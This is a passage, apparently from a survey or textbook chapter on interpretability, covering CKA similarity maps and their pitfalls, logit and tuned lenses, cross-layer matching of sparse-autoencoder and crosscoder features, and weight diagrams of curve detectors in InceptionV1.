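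The layers in the square seemed partly redundant. Linear probes improved little from one layer to the next, and Nguyen and colleagues could remove blocks from the middle of the network with little loss of accuracy. This was not true of networks without the square. However, the ReLUs in these layers switched off about as often as elsewhere, so each layer was still transforming its input. The similarity between layers came almost entirely from the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component from every layer, the square nearly disappeared. Copies of a network trained from different random starts all had a square, but the layers inside one copy's square resembled those inside another's very little.

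In a follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small group of images. Most images had a small value along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These few had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another that differed only in its random initialization. A solid blue image activated the layers of the first network even more strongly, while a solid white image did not. Leaving out the most extreme 10 per cent of images removed the square completely in all three copies of a 164-layer ResNet, and for one copy 1 per cent was enough.

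A single image can have this effect. If one layer consists only of the unit a1 and another only of a2, their CKA on the four images above is 0, because the units are uncorrelated. Adding a fifth image on which both units equal 10 raises it to 0.91. After subtracting the means, the squares in each column sum to 84 and the products of the two columns sum to 80. For single units, CKA is the squared correlation, which is now (80/84)² = 0.91.

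A bright cell in the heat map can mean that two layers treat most images similarly, or only that both respond strongly to the same few images. Recomputing the map without those few images distinguishes the two cases. The evidence on whether the middle layers of a large ResNet are redundant comes from removing blocks and from probes. The heat map mainly helped suggest which layers to remove.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that even early and late layers are fairly similar in vision transformers, while a ResNet's map falls into distinct stages. When they compared the two kinds of network with each other, the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer was less like any part of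 the ResNet.

Part of the explanation is that transformers can combine distant parts of an image from the start. An attention layer has several heads, which gather information independently. Some use only nearby positions, while others use positions across the whole image. Raghu and colleagues found that the output of the first block was most similar to the early layers of a ResNet when they took only its most local heads. Including heads with a longer reach steadily lowered the similarity.

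Skip connections explain more of the uniform map. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of the size of what these connections carry forward to the size of what each block adds, and found it was much higher in the transformer than in a ResNet. When they trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Performance dropped by 4 per cent when the block was in the middle of the network. This experiment supports the explanation better than the maps could, because it changes the supposed cause.

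A uniform map doesn't show that the later blocks do little, though. Suppose the coordinates of a residual stream are independent and equally variable, and each block adds an unrelated vector a fifth as large as the initial stream. With plenty of images, CKA between the initial stream and the stream after k blocks is

1 / (1 + k × 0.2²)

which is 0.96 after one block and still 0.68 after twelve, although everything the blocks add is new. A change of one fifth lowers the score by only about a twenty-fifth because the effect depends on the square of the change.

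*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a general bound of this kind. It uses CKA to compare the layers of language models with and without a system prompt (instructions that come before a user's message) and counts a layer as affected if its average score falls below 0.95. For unrelated additions like those in the example, a score that low requires a change of about 23 per cent. Smaller changes would not count, though some could matter to the output.

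### Where a similarity score misleads

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the scores reflect a loss of information. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. They then compared the CKA distance between the original and reduced layers with the distance between BERT models trained from different random starts. The first distance didn't exceed the second until they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

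This is unsurprising because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. For example, if a layer has one direction of variance 100 and a hundred others of variance 1, deleting the hundred small directions removes half of the total variance, but CKA between the original and what remains is still √(100² / (100² + 100 × 1²)) = 0.995. If one of the small directions encoded the sentiment of a sentence, deleting it would barely change the score.

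Ding and colleagues had more success with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It scales both layers to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared differences that remain. The result lies between 0 and 2. In the example with a hundred deleted directions, it is 2 − 2√0.5 = 0.59, a substantial distance. On BERT, it passed the yardstick after about 85 per cent of the components were removed and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent. A measure related to SVCCA detected the damage sooner, after about 55 per cent. But it also put the seventh layers of two BERT models further apart than the seventh layer is from any other layer of its own model, so it was more sensitive to the random start than to depth.

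In larger tests that varied the depth of the layers or deleted components, Procrustes did consistently well. For one set of models, though, no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance. Like CKA, Procrustes is unaffected by rotation. It gives a distance of 0 for the layer turned by 45 degrees, so it is no better than CKA at matching units.

A low score can also mislead. Suppose one layer is the single unit a1, and the next contains an exact copy of a1 together with 3a2. Later units can still use a1 directly, but CKA between the two layers is only 1 / √(1 + 3⁴) = 0.11, because 3a2 supplies nine tenths of the second layer's variance. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly derives that CKA between two otherwise identical representations becomes small if enough irrelevant noise is added to one of them.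 A dark cell on a heat map may therefore mean that a layer added something without losing what it received.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) deliberately changed representations and found that, in many cases, they could easily alter the CKA score without substantially changing what the model did. One weakness is that CKA is sensitive to shifting a subset of the data points, much like the fifth image in the earlier example.

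Conversely, CKA can stay at 1 while the network fails. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) considers joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a linear map. Rotating the output of a good map never changes CKA, but most rotations make the output unsuitable for the later layers. In the example with four images, suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1), which is positive only for (1, 1). In the rotated layer, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41) and (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0). The unit then outputs 0.41 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them.

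There is a purely statistical fault, too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA can be high for unrelated random data if the layers have many more units than there are images. For two layers of P units each and N images, an approximation they cite comes to

P / (P + N + 1)

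With 10,000 images and 290,400 units, this is 0.97, because each image's dot product with itself grows in proportion to the number of units, even if the activations are random, while the products between different images grow much more slowly. Every layer has these self-products, and in a wide layer they dominate.

Murphy and colleagues examined how the bias in standard CKA affects comparisons with brain recordings. Standard CKA between people's brain activity and the layers of two image networks rose with depth, and it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that responses no longer matched their images. A version of CKA without the bias gave zero for the shuffled data. For one of the two types of recording, it also showed no similarity in the unshuffled data.

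Leaving out the self-products is a good remedy for the bias. Nguyen and colleagues did this for their 2020 maps, so the bias does not explain the bright squares. Using enough images also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models became stable at around 10,000 images, though a stable score can still be biased.

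The other problems come from what the score measures, and better estimation won't remove them. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tried different rules for measuring how alike two images are. All of them were sensitive to the dominant images, though linear CKA produced the strongest squares. A more general response is to test measures against a known answer. *ReSi* (2024) describes two such tests. One checks whether differences in representation go with differences in the models' predictions. The other uses groups of models built so that those in the same group are similar. Such tests can show which measure suits a given purpose, but probably no measure suits every purpose, because a change that is irrelevant to one use of a layer may ruin another.

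### Following the same inputs through the layers

A grid of scores also doesn't show what happens to individual images. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) replaces the grid with a path that has one point per layer and uses a version of CKA as the distance between points. This distance still ignores rotation, so a layer that only rotates its input adds no length to the path.

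One can also trace individual images through the network. Each layer's activations for a few hundred images are plotted on a plane, with one dot per image, and lines connect the dots that belong to the same image. Colouring the dots by class can show the depth at which two classes separate. Alsallakh and colleagues describe this as a typical use of projections.

Some of the movement in such a picture may be spurious. In the example with four images, the rotation preserves every distance between the images. But when a1 is plotted against a2 for the first layer and b1 against b2 for the second, every dot moves by 1.08, more than half the side of the square. Rotating each layer to fit the previous one before plotting, as the Procrustes distance does, removes this movement.

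A two-dimensional plot also hides differences. If the layer has a third unit, the activations (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) coincide on a plot of the first two units. The Grand Tour, an animated projection, smoothly rotates the whole cloud of points so that points that overlap in one view separate in another. Each view is a linear projection, so straight lines in the layer's activation space stay straight on the screen. But with hundreds of units, a viewer will see only a small fraction of the possible views.

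Algorithms such as UMAP and t-SNE make a single flat layout and try to keep similar activations close together, at the expense of other distances. The activation atlases described earlier use UMAP. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that the layout can be very sensitive to the settings, and that a smooth path on the map, such as the one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, may not be smooth in the layer itself.

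To picture the average activation v of one cell of an atlas, Carter and colleagues look for an image whose activation h makes

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

as large as possible. The cosine rewards an activation for pointing in the right direction. Let v be (1, 1). With n = 0, an activation of (3, 0) scores 3 and beats (1, 1), which scores 2. With n = 2, the score of (3, 0) drops to 1.5 and (1, 1) wins. Averaging itself can mislead, however. If a cell contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), its picture shows (1, 1), a combination that neither input produced.

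The atlases become more differentiated from layer to layer. Layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 has a vague area of mammals. By mixed4b, animals have separated from people, with fruit and other food appearing between them. In mixed4c the areas divide into small peninsulas, and they become still more specialised through mixed4d and mixed4e. This broadly matches the heat maps, but it is a comparison by eye of maps that were arranged separately. It doesn't measure how much changed between two layers, and the layout might account for some of the sharper appearance.

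Carter and colleagues compare layers more reliably by showing only the activations that support one class. For "fireboat", the last layer's atlas has activations that clearly support the class. The atlas for mixed4d, three layers earlier, has separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more than "fireboat", so the network needs the water and other surroundings to tell the two apart. The class provides a common reference for both layers, which positions on the map do not. The measure of support is most reliable at the last layer, whose contribution to a class score is linear, whereas for mixed4d Carter and colleagues have to approximate all the later layers by a linear function.

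### Reading each layer as a prediction

Language models allow a more direct version of the same idea. After the last block L, the model rescales the residual stream r and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = U · norm(r_L)

The logit lens applies the same two operations to the stream after an earlier block ℓ:

lens logits = U · norm(r_ℓ)

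One can apply the lens to every block and every token of a prompt and put the highest-scoring token in each cell of a grid. The grid then shows the depth at which the model's final answer first scores highest. Since the stream is a running sum, the lens shows what the model would predict if all the blocks after ℓ added nothing.

But the later blocks do add something, and an early block may store information in a form that only they can use. Suppose a model chooses between "dog" and "cat", and its stream has three coordinates. Ignoring the rescaling, the first coordinate at the end of the network is the logit of "dog" minus that of "cat". After an early block the stream is (0, 2, 2), and the last block adds the second coordinate to the first. The final difference is 2, so the model gives "dog" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. Applied after the early block, the logit lens uses only the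 first coordinate, which is 0, and gives 0.5. The second coordinate already identifies the animal at that point, but a viewer might conclude that the model had not yet identified it.

The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each block:

tuned lens logits = U · norm(A_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible over a large body of text. In the example, the translation can learn to use the second coordinate, and the tuned lens gives 0.88.

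The translation might also learn to use the third coordinate, which the model ignores. If the second and third coordinates are equal throughout the text, the data favour neither, and the translation may take half of its reading from each. Setting the third coordinate to zero would then lower the tuned lens's probability for "dog" to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, while the model's own output stayed at 0.88. The tuned lens shows what one can predict from a layer, which may differ from what the later layers use. Both lenses are also limited to the output vocabulary. A feature that marks text inside quotation marks may be important to later blocks without favouring any one token, and a grid of top tokens would then not show it.

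## Finding the same feature at several depths

A lens may show that a model's answer is readable at block 5 and again at block 12, but not whether one feature carries the answer from block 5 to block 12. Determining that requires a rule for when features at different depths count as the same. Researchers use several such rules, and the same pair of features can match under one rule but not another.

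### Inputs, directions and effects

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines three measures of similarity between features from two sparse autoencoders. Let zⱼ be the activation of feature j, dⱼ its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and E[·] an average over the data.

- Same inputs: E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²])
- Same direction: dⱼ · dₖ
- Same effects: subtract a feature's contribution zⱼdⱼ from the activations, run the rest of the network and record the change eⱼ in the output. The similarity is E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²).

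In each case, 1 means perfect agreement. Suvorikova and colleagues compare autoencoders trained at the same place in a model, but the definitions also work for comparing two depths of a transformer, because its residual stream has the same coordinates throughout. Directions in different layers of a convolutional network are not comparable, so features there can be compared only by their inputs and effects.

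The inputs measure resembles a correlation but does not subtract the means, so features that are active on many inputs can score as similar even if they are unrelated. Two unrelated features score 0.1 if each is active, with strength 1, on 10 per cent of the inputs, and 0.6 if each is active on 60 per cent.

Even if both autoencoders reconstruct their activations perfectly, two features can have an inputs similarity of 1 and a direction similarity of 0, or the reverse. The first case can occur across layers when a block rotates a feature. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and a feature at layer 5 has activation h, either 0 or 1, along the direction (1, 0). A later block reads the first coordinate and adds (−h, h), so by layer 12 the feature lies along (0, 1). It is still active on the same inputs, but its old and new directions are at right angles. If the network's output is the second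 coordinate, removing the feature at either layer lowers the output by h, so the effects also agree.

A block could erase a feature, and a later block could reuse its direction for a different feature. The two features would then have the same direction, but if they are never active on the same input, they have no inputs or effects in common.

A feature can also keep its inputs and its direction across layers but have different effects. Suppose it points along (1, 0) at layers 5 and 12, the output consists of both coordinates, and a block between the two layers copies the first coordinate into the second. Removing the feature at layer 5 lowers both outputs by h. Removing it at layer 12 lowers only the first, because the block has already made the copy. The effects similarity is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

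| What happens between layers 5 and 12 | Same inputs | Same direction | Same effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block rotates the feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction is reused for another feature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The feature stays, and a block reads it on the way | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The last row is a problem for the effects criterion, because an early copy of a feature can always be read by more blocks than a later copy. Under a strict version of the criterion, many features would therefore count as changed when they have only persisted. Most methods for relating depths use inputs or directions instead, and input-based and direction-based methods are likely to disagree wherever features rotate.

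### Matching features after training

The simplest approach is to learn each layer's features separately and pair them afterwards. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this for units in different networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and correlated the units of one copy with those of another over the same images. They compared only layers at the same depth, but later methods use the same pairing rules to match features across depths.

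Semi-matching pairs each unit with its most correlated partner, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. Suppose units A and B correlate with P at 0.9 and 0.8, and both correlate with Q at 0.1. Semi-matching pairs both with P. One-to-one matching pairs A with P and B with Q, because 0.9 + 0.1 is more than 0.1 + 0.8. The match between B and Q is meaningless, even though B has a good partner in P.

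Li and colleagues suspected that one-to-one matching sometimes did much worse than semi-matching because networks can use different numbers of filters for the same feature. If one network uses six filters for faces and another uses five, the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated one. Semi-matching also left some units without a close counterpart, with correlations in the first layer ranging from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The average match was weakest in the fourth layer. Since even two networks trained on the same task don't match completely at the same depth, one shouldn't expect a complete match between different depths.

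*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matches features one-to-one between layers of a single language model, Gemma 2 2B. Its method, SAE Match, needs no data. It pairs features from published sparse autoencoders, which have about 16,000 features per layer, to minimise the total squared difference between the weights of paired features. For decoder directions dⱼ and dₖ of length 1, the squared difference is 2 − 2(dⱼ · dₖ), so minimising the total maximises the total direction similarity.

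These autoencoders have a learned threshold θ for each feature, below which its activation is zero. The thresholds tend to grow with depth, as does the length of the residual stream. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" the thresholds into the weights: they multiply each decoder direction by its θ and divide the encoder weights by it, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For the decoder, the best pairing is now the one that maximises the sum of

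θⱼ θₖ (dⱼ · dₖ)

Suppose features A and P have thresholds of 10, while B and Q have thresholds of 1. The direction similarity is 0.7 for A–P and B–Q, and 0.8 for A–Q and B–P. Without folding, the method pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.6 against 1.4 for the alternative. With folding, it pairs A with P and B with Q, for a total of 70.7 against 16. Folding thus favours pairs of features with similar thresholds, even if their directions match slightly less well.

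Folded matching gave a smaller difference between the folded weights, which is expected because it minimises that difference. Better evidence comes from a language model that compared written descriptions of the paired features and labelled them the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved these ratings. The model labelled almost no pairs in the early layers "same", and the number began to rise only after layer 10. For features matched starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

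Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failures in early layers mainly to differences in how many features each layer's autoencoder activates at once. The average is 141 at layer 2, for example, but 59 at layer 3. Choosing autoencoders with more similar averages improved their reconstructions of the next layer. But the averages only range from 68 to 73 between layers 5 and 9, so these differences can't be the whole explanation. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that features in early layers have more mixed meanings, which makes written descriptions a poor test.

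They also tried skipping a layer by encoding its input, replacing each feature with its partner in the next layer, and decoding the result. Beyond layer 10, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. However, this did no better than skipping the layer without matching features and decoding the input with its own autoencoder. The test is therefore better evidence that one layer changes the stream little than that the pairs are right.

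### Following a feature back to its source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement. For each feature of the residual stream after a block, they look for the most similar decoder direction in three places: the stream before the block, the output of attention and the output of the MLP. The three highest similarities suggest where the feature came from:

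- If only the earlier stream has a good match, the block passed the feature on.
- If the earlier stream and one of the block's parts both match, the block probably processed an existing feature.
- If only attention or the MLP matches, the feature may be new.
- If nothing matches, similarity of direction doesn't explain the feature.

Repeating this from block to block gives a "flow graph", which may extend from the last layer to the first. In Gemma 2 2B, the sources of features were uncertain up to about layer 5. After layer 18, fewer features seemed to come from the MLP alone, and more from the earlier stream alone.

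This classification would mislabel the rotated feature from the first example. Its direction after the block, (0, 1), has a similarity of 0 with its old direction. The MLP's output points along (−1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.71 with the new direction. The feature would therefore look new, although it is active on exactly the same inputs as before.

Laptev and colleagues tested their matches by subtracting a predecessor's contribution and checking whether the later feature switched off. Choosing the most similar predecessor worked much better than choosing at random from the five most similar. This is evidence of influence, but it isn't independent of how they chose the match. If the later feature's encoder and decoder directions are roughly parallel, subtracting a vector nearly parallel to them from the stream will lower the feature's activation almost automatically. For predecessors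 in the MLP or attention output, choosing the best match made little difference compared with removing all five. Features with several active predecessors also lost less activation when only one was removed, so a single line back to the best match may leave out part of a feature's source.

### One set of features for all layers

Training a separate autoencoder on each layer also produces many duplicate features. Suppose two features persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, when three should be enough.

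Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's activations as a separate example. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can vary between layers. For a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and this layer differed between tokens. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

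To measure this, they treated a feature's activations as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. If a feature is active only at layer 5 for half of its tokens and only at layer 12 for the others, the variance for each token is 0, but the variance over all tokens is 3.5² = 12.25. In the models they compared, a feature's variance over all tokens averaged between 54 and 88 per cent of the variance over all features and tokens. Its variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all tokens.

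Part of this could come from the autoencoder. It keeps only the 32 largest activations at each layer and token, so a feature whose strength stays constant might drop out as others grow. It also can't follow a rotation, so if a feature's direction drifts across layers, one learned feature has to replace another partway through. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changes in coordinates by first applying the tuned lens to each layer, but this spread a single token's activations across layers only modestly. However, the correction uses one linear map for a whole layer, and individual features may drift in ways that no such map can undo.

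A crosscoder lets the direction change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one set of activations from all the layers together and give each feature a separate decoder direction at each layer:

z = ReLU( Σ_ℓ E_ℓ x_ℓ + b )

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + c_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation vector of layer ℓ, and E_ℓ and D_ℓ are the encoder and decoder for that layer. Writing d_{i,ℓ} for column i of D_ℓ, the direction of feature i at layer ℓ, training minimises

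Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i zᵢ ( Σ_ℓ ‖d_{i,ℓ}‖ )

The two terms serve the same purposes as in a single-layer sparse autoencoder. The decoder norms ‖d_{i,ℓ}‖ are no longer fixed at 1 and measure how much the feature contributes to each layer. If a feature's norms over four layers are 0, 0.3, 1 and 0.4, it contributes nothing to the first layer and most to the third. The rotated feature would have a norm of 1 at layers 5 and 12, but its directions at those layers would be perpendicular. A crosscoder therefore identifies features by the inputs that activate them, rather than by direction as the autoencoder of Lawson and colleagues does.

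The penalty adds a feature's norms across layers, which affects whether a crosscoder makes features seem more persistent than they are. A feature with a norm of 1 at each of four layers adds 4λ to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as four separate features. If the four directions were treated as one long vector, its norm would be √4 = 2, and merging the features would halve the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, so merging doesn't reduce the penalty. Training still favors merging, though, because the number of features is fixed and each merger leaves room for another feature.

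A crosscoder for an 18-layer language model had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, so the layers share a lot of structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. In a sample of 50 of its features, most had their largest norm at one layer and weakened on either side. The drop was sudden for some features but often gradual, and many had substantial norms at most or even all layers.

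The crosscoder features' directions drifted considerably across layers, even where their norms stayed large, but they were much more stable than chance would predict. Another crosscoder, trained on the stream before an MLP block and on the block's output, had many features with large norms in both places, but the two directions of each feature agreed only weakly on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features, changing only their direction. If so, the rotation in the two-coordinate example is common, and methods that match features by direction will miss some that the network still has. These results are preliminary, but they would explain why a feature can span many layers in a crosscoder yet appear at only one layer for each token in a multi-layer autoencoder.

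### When several layers produce one feature

A feature's norm may rise gradually because several layers build the feature together. This is called cross-layer superposition, where a feature is spread over neurons in more than one layer, instead of over several neurons in one layer as in ordinary superposition. It is plausible in a transformer because every block adds its output to the same residual stream. Two successive MLP blocks can work almost in parallel, each supplying part of a feature, especially if the model has more layers than the computation requires.

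But a rising norm has other explanations. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, one layer might produce the feature and the next might simply amplify it. Suppose the feature should have strength x. In the parallel case, two blocks both read x from the original stream and write

m₁ = x/2, m₂ = x/2

In the serial case, the first block writes m₁ = x/2, and the second reads m₁ and writes it again, so m₂ = m₁. In both cases, the feature has strength x/2 after the first block and x after the second, so a crosscoder could give it the same norms in each case.

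An intervention can distinguish the parallel case from the serial case by removing m₁ only from the second block's input and leaving it in the stream for everything else. m₂ then stays at x/2 in the parallel case and falls to 0 in the serial case. With real blocks, the result may lie in between if the second block uses both the original input and the first block's contribution.

If m₂ falls, it is also possible that the first block computed a different feature that the second block depends on. For example, one block might detect "Paris" and the next might use this to produce "France". If the two always occur together in the dataset, a crosscoder could combine them into a single feature whose direction changes. Texts about Lyon would separate them, because they should activate "France" without "Paris". Inputs like these show whether both blocks are handling the same feature, whereas the intervention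 tests only whether the later block depends on the earlier one.

### Differences caused by the dictionaries

All these methods describe learned features, and a second training run may learn different ones. Suvorikova and colleagues list this among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, and an earlier paper is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). The transcoders discussed earlier have a similar problem. If a feature at layer 11 has no match at layer 12, the network may have dropped it, or the autoencoder at layer 12 may have divided the same information into different features.

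Retraining the autoencoder at one layer gives a baseline for matching features across layers. Suppose 60 per cent of the features at layer 12 have a good match in a second dictionary trained on the same layer, and 55 per cent have one in a dictionary for layer 11. Moving to another layer then lowers the match rate by only five percentage points, although a reader who saw only the 55 per cent figure might conclude that nearly half the features were new. SAE Match and feature flow use one published dictionary per residual layer in their main experiments, so their unmatched features could come from differences between training runs or between layers.

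Some apparent differences come from how finely a dictionary divides a property. If one dictionary has a feature that another splits into four equally strong parts, active on separate inputs, the inputs similarity between the whole and each part is √(1/4) = 0.5. No part would pass a threshold of 0.7, although the four together match the whole perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues address this with optimal transport, which divides each feature's weight (its share of the total mean squared activation) among several partners so that the total weighted dissimilarity is as low as possible. In this example, each part would receive a quarter of the weight. The version based on inputs needs only the activations on the same data, so one could also use it between layers.

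A crosscoder avoids the need to match features between layers, but it can make a feature look persistent when it isn't. Each feature has one activation per token, shared by all layers, and its decoder norms are the same for every token. The crosscoder therefore can't show that a feature is present at layer 5 for one token and at layer 12 for another. Lawson and colleagues tried joining the layers into one long vector and gave up on it partly for this reason. Their single-token results suggest that features often appear at different layers for different tokens.

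Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a more specific reason to distrust the norms. They trained crosscoders on eight places in the middle layers of each of four language models. To measure how widely a feature's norms spread, they divided the sum of its eight norms by the largest, which gives 1 if only one layer has a nonzero norm and 8 if all are equal. They then zeroed each layer's input to the crosscoder in turn, measured the relative change in each feature's activation, and combined the eight changes in the same way. For Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 for the norms but only about 2 for the activation changes. The crosscoder therefore computed the features mostly from one or two layers, even though their norms were spread across nearly all eight.

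Decoder norms are not evidence that a feature draws on many layers, but the feature may still be present in layers that the encoder doesn't read. For example, if eight layers contain identical copies of a feature, the encoder can read one copy and the decoder can reconstruct all eight from it. The decoder norms would then be equal, giving a score of 8, while the activation score would be 1. The norms show which layers a feature's activation helps to predict, and the activation score shows which layers the encoder uses, but neither measures what the network itself does.

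Demou and colleagues wanted crosscoders to use more layers, so they computed every layer's weights from the same shared factors (arrays of numbers that are multiplied together) and randomly hid whole layers during training. They kept the parameter count about the same as in a standard crosscoder. Together, the changes doubled the average activation score for Pythia-410M. But hiding layers rewards features that the crosscoder can read from several places, so the higher score partly reflects the training. The features also seem to have improved for another reason, because sharing factors without hiding layers left the activation score at about 2 yet gave the best results for classifying texts with single features. On Gemma 2 2B, the average classification score (F1, where 100 is perfect) was 51.2 for a standard crosscoder, 81.9 with shared factors alone and 73.0 when layers were also hidden.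 These figures come from single training runs.

Norms can also mislead in crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that features whose norms make them appear exclusive to one model tend to respond to unrelated things and activate unusually often. Features that appear to belong to a single layer deserve the same suspicion until someone checks which inputs activate them.

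## Reading how image features are built from the weights

Reading the weights can show how a network computes a new feature from earlier ones, which even a reliable match between features at two depths doesn't show. Image networks are the easiest place to start, because their weights connect channels that people can often picture and name. The best-known work of this kind is a series of articles on InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues began in 2020 in the online journal Distill. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain how to draw diagrams of the weights. They believe nobody had previously mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

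### Drawing the weights between two channels

The weights between two convolutional layers have four indices: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. If one fixes the two channels, a small grid of weights remains. This grid is a kernel slice. The contribution of input channel i to output channel j at position p is

Σ over x, y of W[x, y, i, j] · aᵢ(p + (x, y))

where aᵢ is the activation of channel i, and x and y run over the cells of the grid. The layer adds up these contributions from all input channels, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. For a 5-by-5 filter, the slice has 25 weights, which a diagram can show as 25 coloured squares. A positive weight means that the earlier channel excites the later one when it is active at that position. A negative weight means that it inhibits it.

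The arrangement of the weights matters as well as their size. Suppose a unit's 3-by-3 slice for windows has 1 in each cell of the top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row. Its slice for wheels has the same rows in the opposite order. If windows fill the top row and wheels fill the bottom row, each with activation 1, the unit receives 3 + 3 = 6. If they swap places, it receives −6, which the ReLU turns into zero. The weights in each slice add up to 0, so a map that shows only this sum for each pair of channels would make both windows and wheels look irrelevant.

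Voss and colleagues put a feature visualization of each of the two channels beside the slice, because a grid of coloured squares doesn't show what the channels respond to. A unit has one slice for every input channel, so they usually show only those with the largest weights, side by side. A 5-by-5 filter with 256 input channels has 6,400 weights in 256 slices, and a reader may see only five or ten of those slices.

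One can also group the weights by position. At each cell of the grid, the weights for all the input channels form a direction in the earlier layer, and activation maximisation can produce an image for that direction. For the car unit in layer mixed4c, these images show windows above wheels. This gives a quick overview of all the inputs, but works poorly if the unit responds to several unrelated things at the same position, because one image must represent them all.

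The weights in such a diagram are exact, but the pictures next to them have all the weaknesses described earlier. If the picture at one end of a slice is misleading, the reader will misunderstand which features those weights connect.

### Curves built from simpler curves

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues examined the 5-by-5 slices of weights that connect these units to the curve units in mixed3a, the layer before. When the earlier and later units have the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore responds when the earlier unit detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer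 curve. Earlier units with the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit all along the curve. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later unit.

The inhibition may also explain why the later units are more selective. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) found that the curve units in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b don't. Suppose a curve activates the mixed3a unit for its orientation with strength 1 and the unit for the opposite orientation with strength 0.3. If a mixed3b unit adds the activation of the mixed3a unit that shares its orientation and subtracts that of the opposite unit, its preferred curve gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The opposite curve gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU sets to zero.

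Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four concern what activates the units: optimised images, photographs from the dataset, artificial drawings, and photographs rotated step by step. As a photograph turns, one unit's activation gradually falls while that of the unit for the next orientation rises.

*Curve Detectors* reports detailed tests of unit 379 in mixed3b. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. The strongest activations were rare and came almost entirely from curves, but many images that activated the unit weakly didn't seem to contain a curve. When the researchers weighted images by their contribution to the unit's average activation, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. In many of the doubtful cases, they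 found faint curves when they visualized which mixed3a units had activated unit 379.

Drawings gave a clearer result. Simple curves activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. Sharp angles activated it less, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded them into arcs. However, tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" is only an approximate description.

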